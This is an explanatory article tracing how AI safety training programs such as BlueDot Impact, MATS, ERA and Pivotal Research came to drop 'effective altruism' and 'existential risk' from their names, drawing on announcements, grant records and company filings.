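# How AI safety training organizations dropped effective altruist and existential-risk names

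## What did the old names mean, and what counts as a renaming?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field came through short courses, fellowships and mentored research programs, most of them run by small nonprofits. Several of those nonprofits grew out of groups with "effective altruism" or "existential risk" in their names, and between 2022 and 2024 the best known of them took names with neither phrase. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, came out of an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England. MATS, a research mentoring program, used to be called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. ERA came out of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, and Pivotal Research used to be called the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative.

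Whether this amounts to a retreat from effective altruism depends partly on what people understood the old names to mean and partly on what kind of change each organization made.

### A movement and a subject

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, named in 2011, whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), an article in Stanford University's student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, described it as a philosophy of doing good "based on evidence rather than intuition or tradition", with an emphasis on steering college students toward high-impact careers. The movement has local groups, conferences, donors and an online forum. Its causes include providing malaria nets and improving the treatment of farm animals, and many members and donors prioritize risks from AI.

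An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent collapse of civilization would count, even if some people lived through it. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a wider term that covers worldwide disasters, including ones humanity would recover from. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt over a century.

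Effective altruism is a movement and existential risk is a subject, and a person can take up either without the other. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities may have no view about human extinction. Paul Edwards, who helped found the Stanford initiative, had worked on climate change for 30 years, and before that on the role of computers in nuclear war.

The two labels still often appeared together, because a common line of thought in effective altruism leads to concern about existential risk. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism, told The Stanford Daily that many effective altruists want the future to go well, and so want to prevent catastrophes that would end it or permanently ruin it. Some organizations were also linked. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according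 to its entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In Chicago, the university's effective altruism group advertised the Chicago School of Existential Risk, a 12-week summer research program on AI and biosecurity, on its website.

"Existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" (GCR) are harder to distinguish in practice than by definition. The Stanford initiative had existential risks in its name, but its stated goal was to prevent global catastrophic risks. The newspaper explained these as threats to destroy civilization or the whole species, which is close to the usual meaning of existential risk. Stephen Luby, the initiative's other faculty leader, used a similarly strict standard. His course on human extinction did not treat COVID-19 as a global catastrophic risk, since the worst cases it dealt with were "things with no hope of recovery". CHERI also gave its purpose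 as mitigating global catastrophic risks while it still had "existential" in its name. A program's switch from "existential risk" to "GCR" is therefore poor evidence that its subject has changed, since it may only be adopting as its name a phrase already in its mission statement.

### How the Stanford initiative began

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of a course. Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, wrote to Edwards, whom Stanford had just hired and whom he had never met, to ask whether he wanted to teach a class on preventing human extinction. By its second year the class had about 100 students. Luby recalled that "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" then contacted him, as did Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

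SERI opened on May 15, 2020. The Stanford Daily listed four founding partners: the university's program in Science, Technology and Society, its Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford Global Health, and "the existing local effective altruism community". Open Philanthropy was to fund 10 to 20 summer projects by undergraduates, with stipends of $7,500. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists a grant of $1.5 million over two years, awarded in January 2021 for "student education about global catastrophic risks", and mentions support from December 2019, before SERI opened. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* reports that by June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $125,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $60,000.

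The effective altruism movement supplied one of SERI's four founding partners, as well as student organizers who went on to run most of the early programming, and donors close to the movement supplied much of the money. SERI's name did not refer to the movement. A Stanford sophomore who saw a SERI poster would have read the name of a university and an alarming topic. Only someone who already knew the field would have connected the name with effective altruism, so dropping "existential risk" hides the link only from people who could already recognize it.

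### The -ERI groups

In *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, Founders Pledge recommended SERI to the entrepreneurs whose giving it advises. It argued in part that prestigious universities watch each other, so if SERI did well, other top schools might start something similar.

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a network of students and academics, started in April 2021. Its main activity was a paid summer research fellowship, for which it had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*. Its founder, Nandini Shiralkar, was an engineering undergraduate who won one of the University of Cambridge's social impact awards for 2021/22, according to the university's *Nandini Shiralkar*. By the end of 2022, in *Announcing ERA* (2022), Shiralkar listed CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI, and said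 these were only the ones she knew of.

Despite their matching acronyms, SERI, CERI, CHERI and BERI were separate groups. SERI was part of a Stanford research center, with professors in charge. CERI was a student-founded project, and CHERI belonged to a national effective altruism organization. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that supports university research groups, and money for the others sometimes went through it. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended a $210,000 grant to BERI to pay the stipends for SERI's summer fellowship. Because the groups were set up so differently, a name change at one could mean something quite different from a name change at another.

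### What a training program does

Some training programs are courses with set readings and group discussion, while others are fellowships in which each participant does a supervised research project. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a fair idea of how a fellowship now works. For winter 2027, ERA plans to select about 30 to 35 people through an application form and two interviews. They will spend ten weeks in Cambridge on a £10,000 stipend, and ERA will also pay for travel, visas and meals during working hours. Each fellow has a mentor, an outside expert who discusses the substance of the research with them for an hour a week, and a research manager from ERA's staff, who keeps the project on track. At the end, fellows present their work at a symposium and submit written work, such as a policy brief or a technical report.

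ERA chose 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants in 2023. Shiralkar told Trinity College, Cambridge, in *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* that she saw the program mainly as "a hub for building a community among peers who share a common mission". She hoped that fellows would leave as better researchers, whether or not they published. The name of a program with that aim is particularly important because it has to attract applicants who may never have heard of the field, and it stays on fellows' CVs afterwards.

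### Four kinds of name change

People in the field tend to call any new name a "rebrand". The word covers at least four different events:

- *Retitling*: the same organization or legal entity carries on under a new name. In 2024 CHERI's organizers announced, in *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* (2024), that it "is now Pivotal Research".
- *Spin-off*: a new organization takes over a project from an older one, which may carry on under its old name. ERA took over CERI's summer fellowship in this way, and CERI went back to being a student group.
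- *Dropping a parent's name*: a project keeps its own name and removes its host's. Open Philanthropy made early grants for the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS) Program"; later Open Philanthropy grants went to "MATS Research".
- *Giving an old acronym a new meaning*: the letters stay and the words behind them change. In February 2025 the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, still AISI.

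The British case comes from outside the training programs, but it shows that an acronym can stay the same while an organization's work changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute gave up its work on societal risks such as misinformation and bias at the same time, though it kept the same four letters. ERA is the closest example among the training programs. Its letters stood for Existential Risk Alliance when Shiralkar announced it, but ERA now introduces itself on its website by the letters alone, without giving them a new meaning.

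The kind of change affects how much anyone can infer from a missing word. Suppose an effective altruism group runs a popular course, and the people who teach it set up a separate charity for it, with a name that describes the course. The parent group keeps "effective altruism" in its name. The course has lost the label, but nobody had to decide against it. Founders may also spin off a project to get away from the parent's reputation, so the missing label is weak evidence of rejection and needs support from something the founders said or did.

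Changing an existing name is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice, because the organization gives up a name that applicants and funders already know. But it often doesn't show which word the organization wanted to drop. The organizers of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative wrote in *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* that they changed the name because their projects were no longer confined to Switzerland. That explains why they dropped "Swiss", but not why they also dropped "existential risk".

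The same difficulty is greater when a program drops its parent's name. "SERI" stands for Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, so a program that cuts it removes both a university and a subject from its name, and may have cared about removing only one of them. The parent itself was still using its full original name in 2025, when *SERI Summer Fellowship* invited Stanford students to apply.

Funders' labels for a program can also shift, and the program has no say in them. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £661,720 for ERA's fellowship. Good Ventures lists the grant under "growing and empowering the EA community" in *Existential Risk Alliance*, while Open Philanthropy lists it under growing "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Anyone who judged ERA's closeness to effective altruism by its funder's category would get a different answer from each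 website.

### FTX, and what to ask of each case

The collapse of FTX is background to all of these changes. FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars it could not pay. A New York jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had been effective altruism's most famous donor and had said he set out to get rich in order to give the money away, so critics could blame the movement's ideas for the fraud. Many of the movement's organizations had also taken his money.

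Shiralkar announced ERA about a month after the bankruptcy, and other new names followed. The timing is a reason to suspect a connection, but it isn't enough to establish one. Three questions help to test for a connection in each case.

A new name on a website doesn't show what changed legally, because it may belong to the same company as before, a new one, or no company at all. Some programs have no charitable status of their own and rely on a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for them. Such a program may change its name, become independent of its sponsor, or do both.

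An announcement from the month of a name change is better evidence of the organizers' reasons than a recollection from years later, after the outcome is known. But an announcement is also advertising, and organizers who wanted to distance themselves from a scandal would have had little reason to say so in it. A failure to mention effective altruism is therefore weaker evidence than a specific reason that readers can check against what the organization did next.

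A program's leaders, funders, mentors and work can all stay the same when its name changes. When Open Philanthropy described its 2023 grant to ERA, a new project with a new name, it treated the grant as a continuation of its March 2022 support for "the previous iteration of this fellowship (under a different name)".

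## What became of Effective Altruism Cambridge?

Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) formed when three older groups merged under that name. They were Future of Sentience Cambridge and the Cambridge branches of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. EA Cambridge's invitation to its launch party, *EA: Cambridge Launch Event*, gives the date as Friday, April 28, which matches the 2017 calendar.

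By the summer of 2022, the name Effective Altruism (EA) Cambridge covered a student group, a company and a team that ran online courses. The course team left to found BlueDot Impact, the company took the name Meridian 21 months later, and the student group kept the old name. People sometimes say that EA Cambridge "became" BlueDot, which wrongly implies that all of EA Cambridge decided to drop its name.

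| Old name | New name | Legal entity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals and Alternative Protein Fundamentals (the course team) | BlueDot Impact | BlueDot Impact Ltd, a new company | Founded August 2022; company registered June 27, 2023 |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | Meridian Impact CIC, or "Meridian" | The same company, registered September 30, 2021 | May 8, 2024 |
| Effective Altruism Cambridge (the student group) | No change | University student group | Old name still in use in 2026 |

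BlueDot is therefore a spin-off, and Meridian is a retitling.

### The course team leaves

Dewi Erwan was executive director of EA Cambridge before he co-founded BlueDot, according to *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), the web page for an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He had put together pilot courses on several global problems and found Jamie Bernardi to take on the one about AI safety. Bernardi, a physics graduate, had left a job as a machine learning engineer to do safety research on his own.

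In *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi recalled that he began running the AI course in 2021 and meant to continue his research alongside it. Demand grew so sharply that the courses displaced his research. He, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot in August 2022 "off the back of that demand", with a seed grant from a foundation he didn't name. The plan was probably a little older, since Open Philanthropy mentions support for BlueDot from June 2022.

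BlueDot had no company of its own for roughly its first ten months. Its founders described it as a "non-profit project", and its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD*, gives June 27, 2023 as the date of incorporation. The founders didn't say which legal body held the project's money and contracts before then. It may have been EA Cambridge's own company or a fiscal sponsor elsewhere. If it was EA Cambridge's company, BlueDot separated from it legally well after taking its new name.

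BlueDot Impact's founders, Erwan, Bernardi and Saunter, explained the move in a December 2022 post on the EA Forum. They wrote that the new organization aimed to increase the number of people working on some of the world's most pressing problems "in an informed way", and that they had created it "so that we could focus solely on the courses". They gave no other reason for leaving and did not express a wish to get away from the effective altruism label. They also didn't mention EA Cambridge, and introduced themselves only as the people mainly responsible for earlier rounds of the two courses.

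Their stated reason, that they wanted to work only on courses, fits well with what they did over the first few years. Before the announcement, they had already spent several months working with teaching experts on the discussion sessions, writing down how they designed courses, and collecting opportunities for people who finished. At the start of 2023, the courses were still on a static web page, and moving one student to a different discussion group took a staff member five to ten minutes. By the end of the year, according to BlueDot Impact's own review, a team no larger than before had redesigned its AI alignment course, written new ones on AI governance and pandemics, and built its own course platform and video-call system. It could also launch a course every month instead of every four or five months.

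BlueDot now runs in-person programs as well as courses, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. This change of strategy came years later, so it is little reason to doubt what the founders said in 2022.

The team left to focus on courses, but that aim doesn't explain its new name. It could have kept the link to effective altruism visible with a name like "EA Courses". The announcement referred to "high-impact careers" and pressing problems, and EA Cambridge's student group still describes its own aims in nearly the same words. EA Forum readers would have recognized this language, which a stranger would have taken for ordinary careers advice.

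### When BlueDot announced itself

The announcement appeared between 22:36 UTC on December 6 and 17:46 UTC on December 9, 2022. The EA Forum's lists of new posts before and after that period don't include it. A weekly forum summary supported by the research organization Rethink Priorities covers it among the posts of December 5 to 11.

That puts it 25 to 28 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and a few days before Sam Bankman-Fried's arrest on December 12. Shiralkar announced ERA on December 13. The forum was in turmoil during those two weeks. Users were collecting proposals for changing the effective altruism community, and one suggested that the movement was losing its more moderate members through "evaporative cooling". A question about why the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, drew 341 comments.

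BlueDot introduced itself in the post four weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, but the team had chosen the name earlier. The name was already public on November 30, when the podcast Hear This Idea put it in the title of its interview with Erwan. The team had founded the organization in August and, by Erwan's account, considered a problem with this particular name in August and September, before FTX's troubles became public.

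### Choosing a name that someone else had

Most of what is known about the choice comes from a comment Erwan left under the announcement. He had started thinking about alternative names in the summer of 2021, and the team had "brainstormed and evaluated many different names since then". He wrote that "BlueDot Impact" was "overwhelmingly preferred" by both the team and the people they surveyed. The founders didn't explain the name in the announcement, but it probably alludes to the "pale blue dot", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for the Earth seen from deep space.

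Erwan didn't mention how many people took the survey, whether they came from inside the movement, or which names they could choose from. If none of the options included "effective altruism", the team had decided to drop the term before it asked anyone, and the result shows only which of the remaining names people liked.

Summer 2021 is also an odd date to start looking for an alternative, because Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC wasn't registered until September 30 of that year, after Erwan had begun to think about other names. Perhaps he wanted a new name only for the courses, which would fit the reason in the announcement. He may instead have wanted to rename the whole group and not succeeded, but his comment is too short to settle it.

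The first question under the announcement was why the team had picked "BlueDot" when another project in biosecurity, the field that works on preventing pandemics and biological attacks, already had the name. The overlap was awkward because the founders planned their own biosecurity course. Erwan almost certainly knew of the other BlueDot, since he was a biosecurity adviser to the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, and he didn't claim otherwise.

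He replied that the team did not expect the overlap to cause "significant issues". They had discussed how much trouble it would cause each organization, and had taken advice from people inside and outside biosecurity. He said people would not confuse the two because the new organization taught courses on many global problems, so its work looked different. Its branding was different too, and the team always used the full name "BlueDot Impact". Most people would also see the websites of the individual courses before they came across the organization behind them.

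Another commenter noted that this left unclear whether the other BlueDot had been happy for the team to use the name, or had objected and the team had gone ahead anyway. Nobody from BlueDot answered in the thread. Someone else, who had both BlueDots in their biosecurity network, was "a little annoyed".

The name still causes confusion. In a 2026 description of itself, BlueDot Impact warns readers that it is "NOT the Canadian infectious disease tracking company", which is probably the BlueDot the commenters had in mind, nor a San Francisco note-taking app of the same name. It has also stopped keeping its promise to always use its full name. Its web address now contains only "bluedot", and its job advertisements mention "the BlueDot courses".

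The team evidently wanted this name enough to accept a known drawback. That makes a hurried choice in the weeks after FTX collapsed even less likely, but it doesn't show what they disliked about the alternatives.

### What the courses were called

Most early participants probably saw the course's name before BlueDot Impact's. On December 13, 2022, Bernardi opened applications for the "AGI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment Course". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The course ran from February to April 2023 and took about four hours a week, with eight weeks of reading and small online discussion groups followed by a four-week project. BlueDot presented it as the work of "the same team as for previous rounds, now under a new project".

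Neither AGI Safety Fundamentals nor its sister course on replacements for animal products, Alternative Protein Fundamentals, had ever had "effective altruism" or "existential risk" in its name. When BlueDot took over from Effective Altruism Cambridge, the effective altruist label therefore disappeared only from the host's name. Applicants to AGI Safety Fundamentals would have seen the same title in 2022 and 2023, and would have noticed a difference only if they looked up the organizers.

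The course's name changed from "AGI Safety Fundamentals" to "AI Safety Fundamentals" around the middle of 2023. In EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, a dated list of posts, one user asks for reflections on the "AGI Safety Fundamentals course" on May 18, 2023, and another invites people to an informal "AI Safety Fundamentals" group on June 4. These dates are approximate, since forum users may have been loose with the names. The two names also overlapped for a while. In *Getting started in AI safety & alignment*, a podcast episode with Bernardi, Soroush Pour sends listeners to AI Safety Fundamentals and in the same introduction remembers taking "AGI Safety Fundamentals 101". Bernardi had switched completely to the new name by the autumn of 2023. He wrote in his college magazine that he had started running "AI Safety Fundamentals" courses in 2021, although the course then had its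 older name.

During 2023 BlueDot worked hard to keep its brands separate. It gave each its own website, and its review of the year lists three: BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Fundamentals and Biosecurity Fundamentals. Erwan had warned in 2022 that this arrangement "might change with time", and by 2026 the courses appeared under BlueDot's own name, with short descriptive titles: AGI Strategy, Frontier AI Governance, Technical AI Safety and Biosecurity. "AI Safety Fundamentals" remained in use only as the name of the community for former participants. In August 2026 an EA Forum user advertised a reading group for the "BlueDot AGI Strategy Curriculum".

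BlueDot removed "AGI" from the title of its main course in 2023, but the course it now recommends to newcomers has the term in its title.

The biosecurity course went through a similar series of names. In November 2022 the podcast page listed it as "GCBRs [coming soon]", an abbreviation for global catastrophic biological risks that few people outside the field would understand. BlueDot piloted it in 2023 as "Biosecurity Fundamentals: Pandemics", with 100 professionals from medicine, public health and synthetic biology, and now offers "Biosecurity" for people without a background in biology. A wish to be understood is enough to explain the new title, since a doctor who wants to learn about preventing pandemics is unlikely to search for "GCBR". It could also partly explain the move away from "effective altruism", a name that conveys little about a course to people unfamiliar with the movement.

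The alternative protein course is missing from the 2026 list altogether.

### How BlueDot describes its origins

BlueDot's current history page begins in 2021, when it "started as reading groups at the University of Cambridge". The timeline then lists the founding of BlueDot Impact in 2022, a move to London in 2023 and the move of its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It doesn't mention EA Cambridge or effective altruism. In a longer version on a job board, BlueDot Impact says that in 2021 "a handful of us at Cambridge" wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find where to start. There were no courses and few people to talk to, so they started reading groups, which grew into the BlueDot courses.

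Much of the 2026 account agrees with Bernardi's from 2023. But in Bernardi's version, Erwan had developed prototype courses on several of the world's problems, including AI safety. In the 2026 version, the founders were looking for a way into AI safety from the start, and the alternative protein course is missing. The current timeline also places BlueDot's "first AI safety course", with 400 participants, in 2022. Bernardi was running AI safety courses in 2021, and the podcast page links to a retrospective on a round of AGI Safety Fundamentals from that summer. "First" may mean the first that the founders now count as BlueDot's. Someone who relied on the timeline would still conclude that the organization came before the courses, when in fact it grew out of them.

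BlueDot's founders left out the connection to effective altruism from the beginning. They didn't mention EA Cambridge in the 2022 announcement, and Bernardi didn't mention it in his magazine article the next year, even though the magazine printed a photograph of the Cambridge office where the founders conceived BlueDot. The omission hardly mattered on the EA Forum in 2022, because many readers knew where the courses came from. But BlueDot's 2026 job advertisement also leaves out the connection, and a software engineer who comes across it has no other clue.

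The current wording isn't false, since EA Cambridge was a group at the University of Cambridge whose members met to read. But the page still mentions the university, which lends some prestige, and not the effective altruism movement, which would raise questions. Many organizations tidy up their early history this way when they advertise for staff. BlueDot also links from the page to a podcast of more than two and a half hours on how it started, so the short timeline isn't its only account.

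### The company that became Meridian

Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC continued after the course team left. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. In March 2023 the company moved its registered address from Anglesey, in Wales, to 53–54 Sidney Street in central Cambridge. In June Robert Harling, a former community manager of EA Cambridge, became a director, according to Companies House.

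On May 8, 2024, the company changed its name to Meridian Impact CIC. Companies House's *MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC* lists the old and new names under the same company number and incorporation date, September 30, 2021. Of everything that came out of EA Cambridge, this is the clearest case of an organization dropping the words "effective altruism". The change came about 18 months after FTX's bankruptcy and nearly a year after BlueDot became a separate company. It got much less attention than BlueDot's, probably because a shared office in one city is far less visible than online courses.

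Seven months later, on December 9, 2024, Meridian (2024) introduced itself on the EA Forum as "Meridian (formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge)". It described an office with 30 standing desks, free membership funded by a grant from Open Philanthropy, and more than 100 members, including students, researchers and people from think tanks. Many worked on AI safety, and others on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare or progress studies, the study of how technology and living standards improve. Meridian also hosted and supported other people's projects, and planned an incubator for new ones.

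The staff said they wrote the post because most members had found the office by word of mouth and others were missing out. They didn't explain the new name, and Meridian doesn't appear to have published an explanation anywhere else. Companies House has the certificate for the change, which is a formality that doesn't require a reason.

We can only guess why the name changed. A company and a student group were sharing one name and one building, which was an obvious practical problem. The office also had members from fields such as progress studies, who might not have wanted to work under an effective altruism name. And by 2024 the movement's reputation had suffered. Any of these would have been reason enough, and all may have played a part. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee* page is slight evidence for the practical explanation. It lists Harling as "Director of the Meridian Office" who "still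 supports our group and its activities", so the people involved evidently found it useful to have separate names for the office and the group. If the page predates May 2024, the office was called Meridian before the company was, but the page is undated.

Meridian was also open about its origins. Its introduction on the EA Forum gave its former name and addressed "EAs and impact-focused people". This is limited evidence that Meridian was at ease with its past, because an old link to effective altruism is an advantage on that forum. A similar statement on the front page of its own website, where visitors from outside the movement would see it, would be better evidence.

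### The students who kept the name

Effective Altruism Cambridge is still active as a student group, though the phrase "formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge", which is accurate for the company, could lead a newcomer to think otherwise. Of all the successors, the student group is the most like the group that launched in 2017. Its *What We Do* page describes it as "a student group based in Cambridge University" that runs talks, discussion groups, workshops and research groups. It has a student committee and a full-time organizer. On the EA Forum, the group describes itself slightly more broadly, as a community of "both students and non-students".

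Effective Altruism Cambridge was still using that name in 2026. Early that year, a group of its members planned a trip to the movement's conference in San Francisco, titled *EA Cam goes to San Fran*. The university's students' union still listed the organization in August 2026, although the program in the listing dated from the previous autumn. The program offered an introductory fellowship for students with no prior knowledge of effective altruism. Participants would spend the first weeks on the movement's basic ideas, including the large differences in how much good different actions do and reasons to care about the far future. One week's topic was "Smarter than Us". They would then do a research project with a mentor and could compete for a £2,000 prize.

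People at Cambridge can still get an introduction to effective altruism under that name from the student group EA Cambridge, and much of it takes place at Meridian's office. The group holds its Saturday work sessions there. In late 2025, Meridian's public calendar listed socials and talks "By EA Cambridge" alongside its own AI courses and the meetings of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. Visitors to the group's events at Sidney Street must press the buzzer marked "Meridian" to enter.

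## Why did SERI MATS become MATS?

MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Its first participants came from the Cambridge course that grew into BlueDot. The organizers recruited under the name "SERI MATS" until the spring of 2023 and had dropped "SERI" by October. They don't appear to have published a reason, but the program was separating from SERI during the same months, which alone could explain the change.

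The organizers have also twice changed what "MATS" stands for. None of the three versions contains "existential risk" or "effective altruism", so the program's name included either phrase only through the initials of its parent organization, SERI.

| Name | What "MATS" stood for | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| SERI MATS | ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars | Late 2021 to at least spring 2023 |
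| MATS | ML Alignment & Theory Scholars | By November 2023, to at least September 2025 |
| MATS | Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security | By March 2026 |

### A Stanford project in Berkeley

SERI's organizers found candidates for a trial run by asking discussion leaders on the Cambridge course for recommendations, then interviewed the people recommended. Those selected were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks reading about alignment and writing clearer, longer versions of existing research. Their only mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, then decided who should go on to two months of original work. Ryan Kidd, a participant who now runs MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the first cohort ended up with five people.

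The original name was accurate because SERI had started the program and the participants in its first round worked on "alignment theory". The organizers used that term to mean reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments. Open Philanthropy supported the first round with $195,000.

The connection to Stanford soon weakened. The founders, Oliver Zhang and Viktor Warlop, had both worked on SERI's other programs. Kidd suggested improvements to MATS, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang then left to help found the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and Warlop stayed for one more program. Kidd, who had done his doctorate in Australia, took over with Christian Smith. The main research phase took place in Berkeley, across the bay from Stanford.

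### When "SERI" disappeared

In October 2022 the organizers still presented MATS as SERI's program. Their call for applications, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, began with SERI's full name, so applicants read "Existential Risks" before they learned what the program did. The next call, for summer 2023 with a May 7 deadline, also used "SERI MATS" and described the program as a joint initiative of SERI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

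The next call, dated October 21, 2023, appears in the EA Forum's list of Kidd's posts as "Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24!". That title alone isn't proof that the name had changed, because the organizers had always used "MATS" as a short form. Kidd had published *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* on May 4, while the program was still recruiting as SERI MATS. But by December the organizers were clearly treating MATS as the new name. Rocket, Gil and colleagues introduced the program as "MATS, formerly SERI MATS" in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*.

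The organizers therefore changed the name between spring and autumn 2023. They were still recruiting under the old name about six months after FTX's bankruptcy, so they probably didn't drop "SERI" as an immediate reaction to the scandal.

Open Philanthropy changed its description of the program in the same period. In June 2023 it recommended three grants, worth $1,240,840, to the nonprofit AI Safety Support for its "collaboration with Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI)", and described the program as SERI's. In November it recommended two grants, worth $2,641,368, to BERI for a collaboration with AI Safety Support, this time without mentioning SERI. It still regarded MATS as the same program, since it said the new grants followed its June support.

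Open Philanthropy also listed the two sets of grants under different headings. It put the June grants under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and the November grants under risks from advanced AI. The change probably wasn't a deliberate move away from the language of catastrophe, because Open Philanthropy had already put its April 2022 grants for SERI MATS under advanced AI.

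These descriptions give only a rough date for the separation. Open Philanthropy sometimes edits its grant pages after an award, and in January 2023 it revised the amount on the page for April 2022. It may also have noticed the organizers' change months late. Still, the funder and the organizers both stopped mentioning SERI within about half a year, which suggests that the relationship itself had changed.

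### What SERI, BERI and AI Safety Support did

SERI launched and named the program and announced its first rounds, but it doesn't seem to have handled much of the money. BERI received the grants for the first two rounds, and in 2021 the organizers thanked a BERI staff member for help with the financial logistics.

Funding for the third round, in the winter of 2022–23, came through two organizations. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to BERI and another $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support. It described both as collaborating with SERI but did not explain how the organizations divided the work. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) uses the same wording for a smaller grant to Conjecture, an AI company in London.

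None of these grants went to SERI. When the description stopped mentioning SERI in November 2023, the program could keep receiving money through BERI and working with AI Safety Support, as it had for the previous year. The separation was fairly easy because the organizers didn't have to find a new sponsor first.

It's less clear what SERI was still contributing by then. The call for the summer of 2023 gave SERI and BERI equal prominence, which may have reflected work SERI was still doing or only the program's history. If SERI was no longer much involved, the name was already out of date when the organizers changed it.

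### Becoming an independent charity

MATS dropped "SERI" from its name while it still relied on another organization. The organizers advertised the winter 2023–24 round as "MATS", but according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, its fiscal sponsor until 2024 was BERI, a charity with "Existential Risk" in its name. BlueDot's founders had also adopted a new name before registering their company.

The new charity, MATS Research, has 501(c)(3) status, the usual tax status for American charities. It may have legally existed slightly before 2024, since MATS's documents include a Form 990-N for 2023, a short notice that tax-exempt organizations file when they have taken in very little money.

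MATS's list of donations shows the handover from BERI. On January 29, 2024, BERI sent the new charity $1,000, presumably to test the transfer. It sent $499,000 four days later and two payments of $500,000 in May and June. MATS also received $3 million from Open Philanthropy on June 11 and $382,029 in November, which together match the $3,382,029 that Open Philanthropy lists as grants to MATS Research. Open Philanthropy, the program's largest funder, was now paying MATS directly and no longer had to describe it as another organization's collaboration.

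BERI still gave MATS another $450,000 in March 2025, more than a year after the sponsorship ended. There is no sign that the two quarreled, or that MATS tried to avoid taking money from an organization with "existential risk" in its name.

### Separation or avoidance?

The simplest explanation for the shorter name is that MATS was no longer SERI's program. Keeping SERI's initials after it stopped being a partner would have been misleading. Dropping them would be much stronger evidence of a wish to avoid the phrase "existential risk" if MATS had still been part of SERI.

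This doesn't explain why the two separated. MATS's organizers may have wanted to run their own organization, which would be natural for a program that had grown from five participants to 60 in under two years. SERI may have decided that a Stanford research initiative shouldn't lend its name to a residential program in another city. Or one side may have considered the other's reputation a liability. Nobody involved seems to have said publicly which side proposed the separation. When Kidd told Haimes about the early days, he called the first cohort "SERI MATS" without explaining why the name later changed.

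The organizers also dropped "Stanford" from the name, which must have helped recruit people who had never heard of the program. They may have had no right to keep using the university's name.

Kidd's remark in the same interview about reducing "existential, or as we like to say now, catastrophic risk" is better evidence that the organizers thought about this vocabulary, since it sounds like a deliberate change of wording. But he said this after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, at least two years after MATS dropped "SERI". The preference may also be older than the shorter name. On an EA Forum profile that still lists him as co-director of SERI MATS, Kidd wrote that the ideal applicant would want to reduce "global catastrophic risk". The organizers could evidently use the milder phrase without renaming the program.

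Kidd also uses the older vocabulary when writing about himself. His profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, gives the current full name of MATS, mentions that he ran an effective altruism student group for about three years, and says he is "deeply concerned about near-term x-risk". This makes it hard to argue that he wanted to hide his own views. It doesn't show what wording he would choose for a poster at a computer science department, though, because most people who read a grantmaker's profile on Manifund probably already know the term "x-risk".

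On this evidence, MATS dropped "SERI" mainly because the two organizations had separated. A preference for a less alarming name may have made the decision easier, but nothing the organizers wrote in 2023 shows that it did.

### New words for the same letters

The first change to what "MATS" stood for was an added ampersand. In the spring of 2023, the organizers were recruiting for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". By November 15, Kidd was writing "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" in an answer that appears in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, and Open Philanthropy used the same version that month.

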